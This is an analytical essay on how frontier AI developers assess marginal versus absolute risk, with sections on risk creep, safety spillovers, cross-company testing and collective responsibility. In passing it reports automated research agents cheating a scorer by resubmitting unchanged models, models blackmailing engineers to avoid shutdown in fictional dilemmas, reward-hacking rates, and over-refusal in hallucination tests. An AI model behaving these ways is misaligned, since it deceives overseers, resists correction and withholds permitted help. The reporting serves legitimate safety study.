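- The criminal must gain nothing by using both models together. If one model is better at planning and the other at writing code, the pair may be more dangerous than either alone.

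Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Suppose 100 groups want to make a biological weapon and a rival's unguarded model could help them. The company's own safeguards stop nobody if all 100 can find and use that model. But if 30 of them have never heard of it or cannot run it, lowering the company's safeguards would give those 30 the help they need.

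Accidents caused by ordinary use fit the argument less well, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. If one company's chatbot already gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that lowers its standards exposes its own users to bad advice as well.

The argument is weakest for loss of control. A misaligned system could act without any criminal choosing to use it, so a second such system is another chance of catastrophe. If two systems each carry an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. If one company's safeguards hold its own risk to 0.2% while its rival's stays at 1%, the total is about 1.2%. If the company dropped its safeguards because its rival had none, the total would rise by about two-thirds.

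*marginal risk is bs*, a blog post from the newsletter The Real AI, compares this claim with virus research. Its example is a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering another equally careless laboratory would not make its conduct acceptable. Over a year, one such laboratory would have an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic, and two would have a 21.4% chance between them. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes treat one more laboratory working on a familiar virus as adding little risk. But those laboratories, unlike frontier developers, are strictly regulated.

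The post acknowledges that adding the developers' risks together overstates how much one developer contributes when their systems share a flaw or when a single catastrophe would do all the harm. In one commenter's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone, and whichever comes first has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The total risk is 89.3%, compared with 86.4% for two developers, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Its contribution is small only because the other two have already made catastrophe very likely. The third developer could therefore pass a test of marginal risk even though its system would be as dangerous as theirs.

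The research on marginal risk mostly concerns misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues deliberately left AI takeover out of their six-step method. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not when it creates a new one, such as an AI system acting on its own. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no baseline of the usual kind. Without AI, the risk of losing control of AI is zero. If a company measured from that baseline, its system's marginal risk would equal its absolute risk. The marginal risk is smaller than the absolute risk only when the company includes its rivals' systems in the baseline.

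### How small increases accumulate

When each company treats the others' latest models as the baseline, every release can become part of the baseline for the next. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, calls the result "risk creep". Each model adds too little risk to cross a threshold, but the added risk accumulates.

Suppose the models already available create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and four companies each release two new models a year. One possible rule allows each new model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to that risk, while another allows it to raise the existing risk by at most 10%. Both rules allow the next release to raise the risk from 1% to 1.1%. The table shows what happens under each rule if every company uses its full allowance. The numbers are invented.

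| Time | Up to 0.1 points per release | Up to 10% per release |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| After 1 year, 8 releases | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| After 2 years, 16 releases | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| After 3 years, 24 releases | 3.4% | 9.8% |

Every company has obeyed its rule, yet the annual risk has more than tripled under one rule and risen almost tenfold under the other. If the companies had agreed to keep the annual risk within 0.1 percentage points of its original level, it would never have passed 1.1%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth in total risk, as in the right-hand column.

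A limit on each release is also easy to avoid. *marginal risk is bs* points out that a company can move at the same speed in smaller steps. If the limit is 0.1 points, a company could split a model that adds 0.4 points into four successive releases. An annual limit would prevent this, but it would still have to cover the whole industry.

Williams and colleagues compare this gradual process to a frog in slowly heating water and distinguish it from a sudden one. In the sudden process, a careless company might release an unguarded model, and several others might lower their safeguards at once to avoid losing customers. People would probably notice that, but the gradual process could continue for years because each company would be watching only its own small contribution.

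The problem gets worse if the baseline includes models that rivals have not yet released. If two companies each expect the other to release a dangerous model, each can argue that its own will add little risk. Both then release their models, and each appears to have predicted correctly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises this possibility and recommends that companies define clearly what belongs in the baseline.

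European transport regulation also uses a comparison, but a stricter one. Under the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This prevents small increases in risk from building up from one generation to the next. GAMAB also requires comparison with good existing practice, so an AI company could not use a careless rival as its baseline.

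Even GAMAB would not fully control the risk from misaligned AI. It works best when a new system, such as a train, replaces an old one. A new developer's model usually joins the models already in use. If one system carries a 1% risk and another company adds an equally safe one, the new system satisfies GAMAB, but the total risk still nearly doubles.

Other industries also have absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that, under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. An airline would still have to meet the limit even if a competitor were more dangerous.

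### The case for comparing with rivals

The best argument for relative assessment is that absolute risk is very hard to estimate, as Williams and colleagues accept. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence for calculating their probability. None of the twelve companies in the 2025 review stated what probability of severe harm it would accept.

A comparison can require less information than an absolute measurement. If a test overstates two models' abilities by the same amount, the difference between them will still be correct. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) favour comparison in *MARIA* for a similar reason. An organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system often cannot measure the accuracy of either, because the true outcomes arrive late or never, but it may still be able to compare the two.

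This advantage shrinks when a company wants to lower its safeguards. A shared test can show which of two models is more capable, but the company also needs to show that total risk would hardly change. That requires knowing how many attackers would switch models, or how several misaligned systems would interact. Answering these questions is nearly as hard as estimating absolute risk.

Relative assessment also helps a company avoid wasted effort, for example on protecting its weights from theft when an equally capable model is free to download. Its staff could instead work on a danger they can reduce, such as misalignment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how to secure their weights. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

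The claim that a company's model adds little risk beyond an existing one is sensible only if the two models are equivalent in practice. A comparison on the day of release can miss later changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1, an open model with strong reasoning. If such a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and further training by others can weaken its protections. A company that used an early version as the baseline would have to repeat the comparison as people modified it.

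### What a fixed baseline would cost

A baseline fixed at one date, such as 2023, would stop each new release from raising the standard of acceptable danger. It could also be expensive for a company that used it alone. In the example of the biological weapon, suppose a company promised not to release any model that would leave the annual risk above 1.4%, one percentage point more than the 2023 level of 0.4%. The rival's model has already brought the risk to 1.9%, so the company would have to withhold its own model, or spend months strengthening its safeguards, to prevent a further rise of 0.1 percentage points. If every developer kept the same promise, the risk would not exceed 1.4%.

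The Frontier Model Forum makes this objection, arguing that companies could not sustain a fixed standard without common rules for the industry. It adds that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the cheaper laboratory equipment in the example. A fixed baseline would need occasional corrections for such changes, and companies would have an incentive to make the corrections too generous.

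The baseline would cause far fewer problems if it were used only to measure the danger, and not to decide whether to release a model. The company in the example could report that the risk had risen by 1.6 points since 2023 and that its own release accounted for the last 0.1. Anthropic's earlier policy made a similar distinction. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared a model's danger without safeguards to a fixed 2023 baseline, and considered competitors only when deciding which safeguards to require.

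Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which kind of baseline they use, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest to follow, because even when total risk is close to unacceptable, each company may still be able to say truthfully that its next model adds only 0.1 points.

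## What a company can do to lower other developers' risk

A company affects the total risk through its rivals' systems as well as its own. It can give rivals methods that make their models safer, or it can push them to hurry and take less care. A spillover is the effect of one company's work on the risk posed by other companies. A simple ledger puts these effects together:

net contribution = reduction from its own systems + reduction from helpful spillovers − increase from speeding up rivals

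Each entry in the table is the change in total risk, in percentage points, when one of four developers acts. Each developer starts with an independent risk of 5%, as in the earlier example. All the numbers are invented.

| What the company does | Its own risk | Each rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Makes its own systems safer | 1% | 5% | 15.1% |
| Publishes a method that its rivals use | 5% | 4% | 16.0% |
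| Does both | 1% | 4% | 12.4% |
| Makes its own systems safer but pushes its rivals to hurry | 1% | 6% | 17.8% |

If the company takes four points off its own risk, the total falls by 3.4 points. Publishing a method that takes only one point off each rival's risk lowers the total by 2.6 points, because three companies benefit. In the last row, competition cancels more than three-quarters of the reduction the company achieved with its own systems. Competition would cancel the whole reduction if it raised each rival's risk to about 6.3%.

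The row for the published method assumes that all three rivals use it. If two do, the total is 16.8%, and if one does, it is 17.7%. If none do, it stays at 18.5%, however good the paper is. Nobody can observe these percentages for real companies, so a company that claims to have lowered its rivals' risk needs evidence that they changed what they did.

### Research that rivals can use

A published alignment method makes a rival's systems safer only if it works on the rival's models and the rival applies it to them. In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a cheap way to produce such methods by having AI agents do the research.

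The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each tried to correct one fault in a smaller model. The study covered ten faults: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, social bias, violating privacy, complying with jailbreaks, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material the model is processing).

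Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their results on a forum. The agents could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities was disqualified.

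Methods were scored by the share of the gap they closed between the original model and a perfect result. Anthropic reports that the best methods for the ten faults closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also improved results on a test that the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and his co-authors compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

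This comparison favours the agents because they could see a score and try again, while the researchers submitted each idea without testing it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers closed 20% on average, but Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

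In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours it found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This matters because companies may one day ask a trusted model to align a more capable successor. But these two models were almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, a difference of less than two months at the recent rate of progress. Aligning a superintelligence this way would probably mean bridging a much larger difference in capability, or many small ones in a row.

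The agents can only improve what a test can score, and some dangerous failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. The study did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined system might.

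Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even if AI agents are honest, their alignment research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. This is because much of the research involves judgements that people find hard to check. A company would then be confident in a model that it had failed to align. If its rivals had adopted the same method, they would share the error, and their systems might fail together.

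There is good evidence that the methods work on other developers' models. The study used small models from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, and a longer run used a larger one from Zhipu AI. Anthropic has also released the software so that others can align their own models with it. Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary reports that another frontier developer has done so. Until one does, the study counts as a possible reduction in other developers' risk.

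The study does contain evidence of a spillover in the other direction, from published research to Anthropic's agents. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a technique that other researchers published in 2023. On jailbreaks, the agents drew on interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, and edited the internal pattern that leads a model to refuse a request. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents working on sycophancy closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. That comparison rests on single runs, but it suggests that published safety work can help even a competitor that never contacts the researchers.

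### Making safeguards cheaper

Rivals under commercial pressure are more likely to adopt a safeguard that costs them little. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard applies only if Anthropic can do so at similar or lower cost. GovAI's Williams and Freund encouraged other companies to make the same promise. If they did, each company would have a reason to adopt any cheap improvement that another made.

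Alignment training takes computing power and staff time. The method that Claude Sonnet 5 found used about 2,400 training examples, while published training procedures for open-weight models have used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million human or AI preferences. A small developer could manage 2,400 examples. But the method dealt with only the ten faults in the study, and the model had already received some training relevant to alignment, so it does not replace the larger procedures.

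Developers may also reasonably reject a safeguard that makes a model less useful, even if it is free. For three of the seven faults that the human researchers worked on, none of their ideas improved the safety score without reducing the model's general abilities.

Effective protections do not spread automatically. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs a public tracker of their weaknesses. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the tracker's results for prompt injection, citing a TechCrunch report. Across 15 kinds of attack, attackers had a 94.3% chance of compromising a model from Nvidia, but only a 2.3% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google evidently has protections that Nvidia's model lacks. It is unclear from these figures whether Nvidia would find them too expensive, cannot obtain them, or has other priorities. A company that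 wanted to help would have to find out which, since making a safeguard cheaper would not help rivals that lack the knowledge to use it.

### Security against theft

Stronger security can lower the risk from others without any rival's cooperation, because it keeps a thief from becoming another developer. This works only if the thief cannot steal an equally capable model from someone else. As a hypothetical example, if each of four developers had an independent 20% chance of having its model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 59%. If one company cut its own chance to 5%, the overall chance would fall to 51%. If it also shared tools that cut the chance for each of the other three to 10%, the overall chance would fall to 31%.

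So even in security, much of what a company can contribute depends on what its rivals adopt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds a commitment to protect model weights in eleven of the twelve policies it compares. But a company can make that commitment and still leave its weights exposed to a capable state. GovAI reports Karnofsky's claim that the highest of RAND's five security levels is not currently achievable. It would be useful evidence of a spillover if a rival adopted another company's security measures and then withstood an attack by independent testers.

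### Candid reports of failures

When one developer publishes a failure, others can look for it in their own systems. They need enough detail to repeat the test and enough time to act on what they find.

Anthropic published research in 2025 in which models from across the industry faced fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the models took extreme actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic prepared the test materials for release so that other developers could use them, and it continued to work on the problem in Claude, so the research influenced its own later work. If a rival had corrected its own models, that would be stronger evidence that the research helped other developers, but the paper is about Claude.

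OpenAI's report on the attack on Hugging Face shows why early warnings matter. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had detected abnormal activity by its agents as early as May, about two months before the attack. A public warning in May would have given other developers a reason to check their own agents sooner. After the attack, OpenAI restricted its agents' internet access and isolated its test environments more strictly. These changes lower OpenAI's own risk but help rivals only if rivals copy them.

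A company can make its reports more credible by inviting an outsider to check them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against people's interests. They judged the risk that the models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released an independent review by METR at the same time. The pilot was practice for the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes regularly.

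Williams and Freund wrote on GovAI's blog in 2026 that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic. They also noted that California's law and the European Union's code of practice call for broadly similar information. Regulators may therefore do more than Anthropic's example to get other companies to produce this kind of report.

### Testing one another's models

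In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Such tests make a rival's systems safer if they reveal a fault the rival missed and the rival then fixes it.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested four OpenAI models alongside two of Anthropic's. An agent built on Claude played the user in thousands of invented situations, often long and unusual, and another copy of Claude scored the replies. None of the models was severely misaligned. Overall, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make drugs. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy.

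OpenAI found different weaknesses in Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time in hallucination tests, which made it less useful, and that some jailbreaks worked better on Claude than on OpenAI's models. Each company learned something about the other's models that the developer's own tests might not have emphasised.

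The results are a poor guide to which company was safer. Both companies had switched off some of the filters that normally protect users. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and knew much more about its own models, so it prioritized broad patterns over precise numerical comparisons.

There is little evidence that either company changed a model because of the exercise. Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's results taught Anthropic about limitations in its models, and that testing OpenAI's models improved Anthropic's own tools, but they do not link the results to a particular correction. OpenAI (2025) pointed out that GPT-5, which it had launched since the tests, was substantially better on sycophancy. But GPT-5 came out within about two months of the tests, so OpenAI had probably made most of that improvement before the tests.

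Joint testing did not immediately become routine. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access shortly afterwards, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude for competitive purposes. Researchers at both companies still said they wanted to continue joint testing.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revived the subject. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that talks were continuing and that the agreement would be legally binding, cover models already on sale, and forbid either company to keep the other's data. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeated a podcast's account that the companies had abandoned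 the deal for unknown reasons. The outcome is uncertain because Ehsan writes for an investment site and had the news second hand.

Elon Musk has proposed a more demanding arrangement, in which the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones would let competitors test their models before release. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the competitors could use their own tests, especially for deception and for help with biological or nuclear weapons, and could publicise any serious problem that the developer left uncorrected. The threat of publicity would give the developer a reason to correct problems, which the 2025 exercise lacked. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that Musk said his rivals had not accepted the idea.

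They have several reasons to hesitate. Ehsan notes that a tester learns where a rival's model breaks and collects answers that could be used for distillation. A developer that released a model after a written warning could also face much greater liability if the model later caused harm. But fear of liability would also be one of the main reasons for a developer to take the warning seriously.

Looser cooperation has apparently begun. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that, by mid-September 2026, OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. The claim came from OpenAI's head of global affairs, who described joint work but did not report a change in any company's models.

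### Setting an example

The spread of frontier safety policies is the best-documented case of companies following one another. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR could compare twelve published policies.

Lawmakers then made the voluntary practice mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a policy. According to GovAI, the companies' policies were also a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. Anthropic was not the only reason other developers adopted these policies, since METR had introduced the idea and governments had organised the summit.

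The policies differ a great deal in what they contain. METR looked for common elements, and the table gives some of its counts.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

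A third of the companies had therefore adopted a policy without any condition for halting development. The gap is wider for misalignment. In METR's list of the dangers each policy covers, only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI name misalignment or loss of control outright, although several others cover related abilities such as automated AI research. Cohere's policy deals with harms such as malware, discriminatory decisions and insecure code, so a company could follow such a policy perfectly and still build a misaligned superintelligence. METR's counts also describe only the written policies, which companies may not fully follow.

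A company can also set a bad example. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. If they weakened theirs after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, as Williams and Freund feared, the loss would count against Anthropic, just as the earlier gain counts in its favour.

In a newer example, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would match it, as Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reports. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Whether these commitments lower anyone's risk will depend on what the evaluators can see and what the companies do when evaluators object.

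### When safety work speeds up the race

Safety research often makes a product better. A model that follows instructions, admits uncertainty and resists prompt injection is less dangerous but also easier to sell. The extra income can pay for a more capable model, and rivals may hurry to keep up.

Automated research makes this problem worse. A company could use a similar team of agents to improve results on capability tests instead of safety tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. Software released to help rivals align their models could therefore also help them develop more capable models faster. In the invented example, suppose the published method takes one percentage point off each rival's risk but the faster pace adds half a point back. The total risk is then 17.3% instead of 16.0%,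 which removes half of the benefit.

This objection is strongest against research that makes agents more reliable over long tasks, where the safety and commercial benefits are almost the same. It is weaker against a report that a certain training method produces deceptive models, or a tool that protects stored weights, because these give rivals little help in building more capable systems. Faster safety progress can also make restraint easier to sustain, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

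### What outsiders could measure

A rival's behaviour is better evidence of whether a company has lowered that rival's risk than the company's papers, projects and promises, which are easy to count. Outsiders could look for such evidence for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Easy for the company to report | Better evidence of a spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Papers and released software | Rivals use the method in released models, and outsiders then find fewer failures |
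| Cheaper safeguards | Savings in its own products | Developers that lacked the safeguard introduce it |
| Security | Money spent | Rivals adopt the measures and withstand independent attacks |
| Reports of failures | Number of reports | Rivals test for the same failure and publish the result |
| Cross-company tests | Number of tests | The developer corrects a fault, and a repeat test confirms it |
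| Setting an example | Promises by other companies | An outside audit confirms that they keep them |

Most of the evidence still comes from the companies themselves. Kumari reported in November 2026 that AI companies still do much of the safety testing of their own models (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Even the study of automated researchers relied on one Claude model to check the honesty of others.

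Gray Swan's tracker is closer to what is needed, because one organisation applies the same tests to many developers. In 25 scenarios designed to reveal reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did very well on prompt injection but very badly on reward hacking, so a single score would not be enough. According to UA.News, Gray Swan says that it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. Gray Swan has also developed tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it rates, and readers should know about such ties.

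Independent testers work without uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make a test's results mean much outside its specific setting. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests later refused harmful requests more often in such tests. A rival's model could therefore score better without behaving any differently in real use.

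Estimating how much a company's safety research helped its rivals requires a comparison with rivals that did not use it, because developers improve for many reasons. In an invented example, a company publishes a method against reward hacking, and over the next year the average rate of reward hacking falls from 50% to 20% at rivals that adopt the method and from 50% to 40% at those that do not. The adopters improved by 30 points, but the others improved by 10 without the method, so at most about 20 points of the adopters' improvement appear to come from it. Even that estimate may be too high, since companies that adopt safety methods are probably more careful in general.

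Outsiders could also measure how a company's launches affect its rivals' testing. They could record how long each rival tests a model before releasing it, and whether that period shrinks after a competitor launches a stronger one. If a company's safety methods spread but its launches cut its rivals' testing time from three months to one, judging the company by its papers alone would overstate its contribution.

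## Sharing credit and blame when no one actor decides the outcome

People usually assign credit and blame by comparing what happens with an actor's action to what would have happened without it. The difference is the actor's counterfactual contribution. The same kind of comparison would show whether a company's safety method helped its rivals. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) begins with a simple case in which a factory owner releases poison into a stream and a girl downstream drinks the water and dies. She would have lived if he had disposed of the waste safely, so he is to blame.

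The test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough on its own to produce it. Suppose two companies each build a misaligned superintelligence, and either system alone would have killed everyone. Each company can truthfully say that if it had abstained, the other's system would have caused the same disaster. Each therefore has a counterfactual contribution of zero, although nobody would have died if both had abstained.

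The clearest sceptical argument about individual responsibility concerns climate change. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) examined a series of moral principles and found no defensible one that obliges individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. His example is a person who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (Blog of the APA, 2016) explains the causal part of the argument with a flood that injures somebody 35 years from now. On this view, one driver is causally responsible for the injury only if his emissions were both necessary and sufficient for it. They were neither, because the flood would have happened anyway and one car could not have caused it on its own.

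Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that it is morally better not to drive wastefully, and denies only that people have a duty not to. He also allows exceptions. If five people are pushing an occupied car over a cliff and three would be enough, a sixth who joins in is neither necessary nor sufficient, but he is still part of the cause because his act is unusual and he means to do harm. Frontier developers don't mean to cause a disaster, but there are only a handful of them and their work is highly unusual, so the defence of the Sunday driver does not transfer easily to them.

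### Parfit's five mistakes

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people reason badly about what they do together. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described five "mistakes in moral mathematics".

One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Four are already willing, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If he joins, he saves no additional miners and the ten people die. Counting equal shares would still make joining look better, because he would be credited with a fifth of the hundred, or 20 lives, instead of ten.

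Counting shares can also lead someone to leave a group that needs him. Suppose only four people can reach the platform, all four are needed to save the hundred miners, and one of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the miners is only 25, so if he counted shares he would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred miners would die. Parfit's alternative is to compare everything that would follow from each choice. By that measure, joining saves no additional lives in the first case and a hundred in the second. This is the counterfactual test, which Parfit keeps as a guide to which act benefits people most.

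Parfit claims that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, neither made a difference to whether he died. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Two companies that each built a lethal superintelligence would be in the same position as X and Y.

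The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, so Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This leaves out Astaire.

The effects of a set of acts also matter when people fail to coordinate. Suppose at least two of three firms must adopt a safeguard to avert a catastrophe, and none does. Each firm can correctly say that adopting it alone would have achieved nothing. Parfit answers that a person who made the best choice available, given what others did, may still have failed to do what he should. He should have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better, and persuaded the group to act if he could. So a firm that never tried to recruit a rival can't defend itself by pointing to its rivals' inaction.

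Ignoring very small chances is also a mistake. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about, but a nuclear engineer should think about the same chance of killing a million. If each of many components in many reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any day, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

The last two mistakes are to ignore very small effects and to ignore effects that nobody can notice. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who used to torture one victim each. Now each presses a button that increases the current to all thousand victims by an imperceptible amount. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before. Developers that each add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk with every release could not excuse themselves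 by saying each increase was tiny.

### A small chance of tipping the outcome

Kagan tries to explain why such acts are wrong without appealing to groups. He defends consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences, and argues that an act that probably changes nothing can still have bad expected consequences.

His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. A customer who buys one chicken usually has no effect on the order. But if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, one fewer purchase would have meant one fewer crate. A customer who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in that position, in which case 25 chickens depend on the purchase. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird as he sold it.

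On most days, no single customer changes how many chickens the butcher orders. If 67 people buy a chicken, he orders two new crates, as he would have for 66. Kagan concedes that the chickens' welfare would give a customer who knew this in advance no reason not to buy one.

The same reasoning can apply to companies. Suppose there are ten, and a safeguard removes a 10% chance of catastrophe if at least six adopt it. One company's choice changes the outcome only if exactly five of its nine rivals adopt the safeguard. The table shows how much the expected effect of its choice depends on what it knows about its rivals. All the numbers are invented, and the rivals decide independently in the last three rows.

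| What the company believes about its nine rivals | Chance that its choice is decisive | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from none to nine is equally likely to adopt | 10% | 1 point |
| Each is 60% likely to adopt | 25% | 2.5 points |
| Each is 90% likely to adopt | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Each is 10% likely to adopt | 0.08% | 0.008 points |

In the first row, the expected effect of one adoption equals the average effect, since ten companies together remove ten points. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that Kagan and others wrongly treat this as the normal case. People usually know something about how far they are from a tipping point, and that knowledge can make the chance of being decisive much smaller than the average implies.

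Budolfson describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this also knows that his purchase has almost no chance of being the one to push sales past 18,000. For the expected effect to be one extra shirt, that chance would have to be about 1 in 5,000. Budolfson thinks that waste and spare stock in real supply chains similarly make a single customer's choice unlikely to affect producers' decisions.

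He also points out that if factory farmers deliberately bred and wasted more animals, a single purchase would have even less effect on the number they raise. Anyone who judged customers only by expected consequences would then have to excuse them because the farmers had become more cruel. Judging by marginal risk has the same flaw, as the earlier example of the newcomer showed.

Budolfson thinks that people are often required to cooperate in such cases, but that expected consequences can't explain why. His objection is weaker for AI companies than for shoppers, because one of ten companies is much more likely to decide the outcome than one of millions of customers. But it does apply if a company has good evidence that its rivals will go ahead whatever it does.

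The philosopher Julia Nefsky has questioned Kagan's claim that every such case contains a tipping point. Kagan reasons that if a torture victim reports no pain when no switches are on and great pain when a thousand are, his report must change at some switch. Nefsky replies that there may be no sharp boundary. A fish population, for example, may become unable to recover without the loss of any particular fish having made the difference. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) judges that she exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion was false. The dispute matters more for a gradual decline in the industry's standards of care than for extinction, which either happens or doesn't.

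### Who belongs to the group

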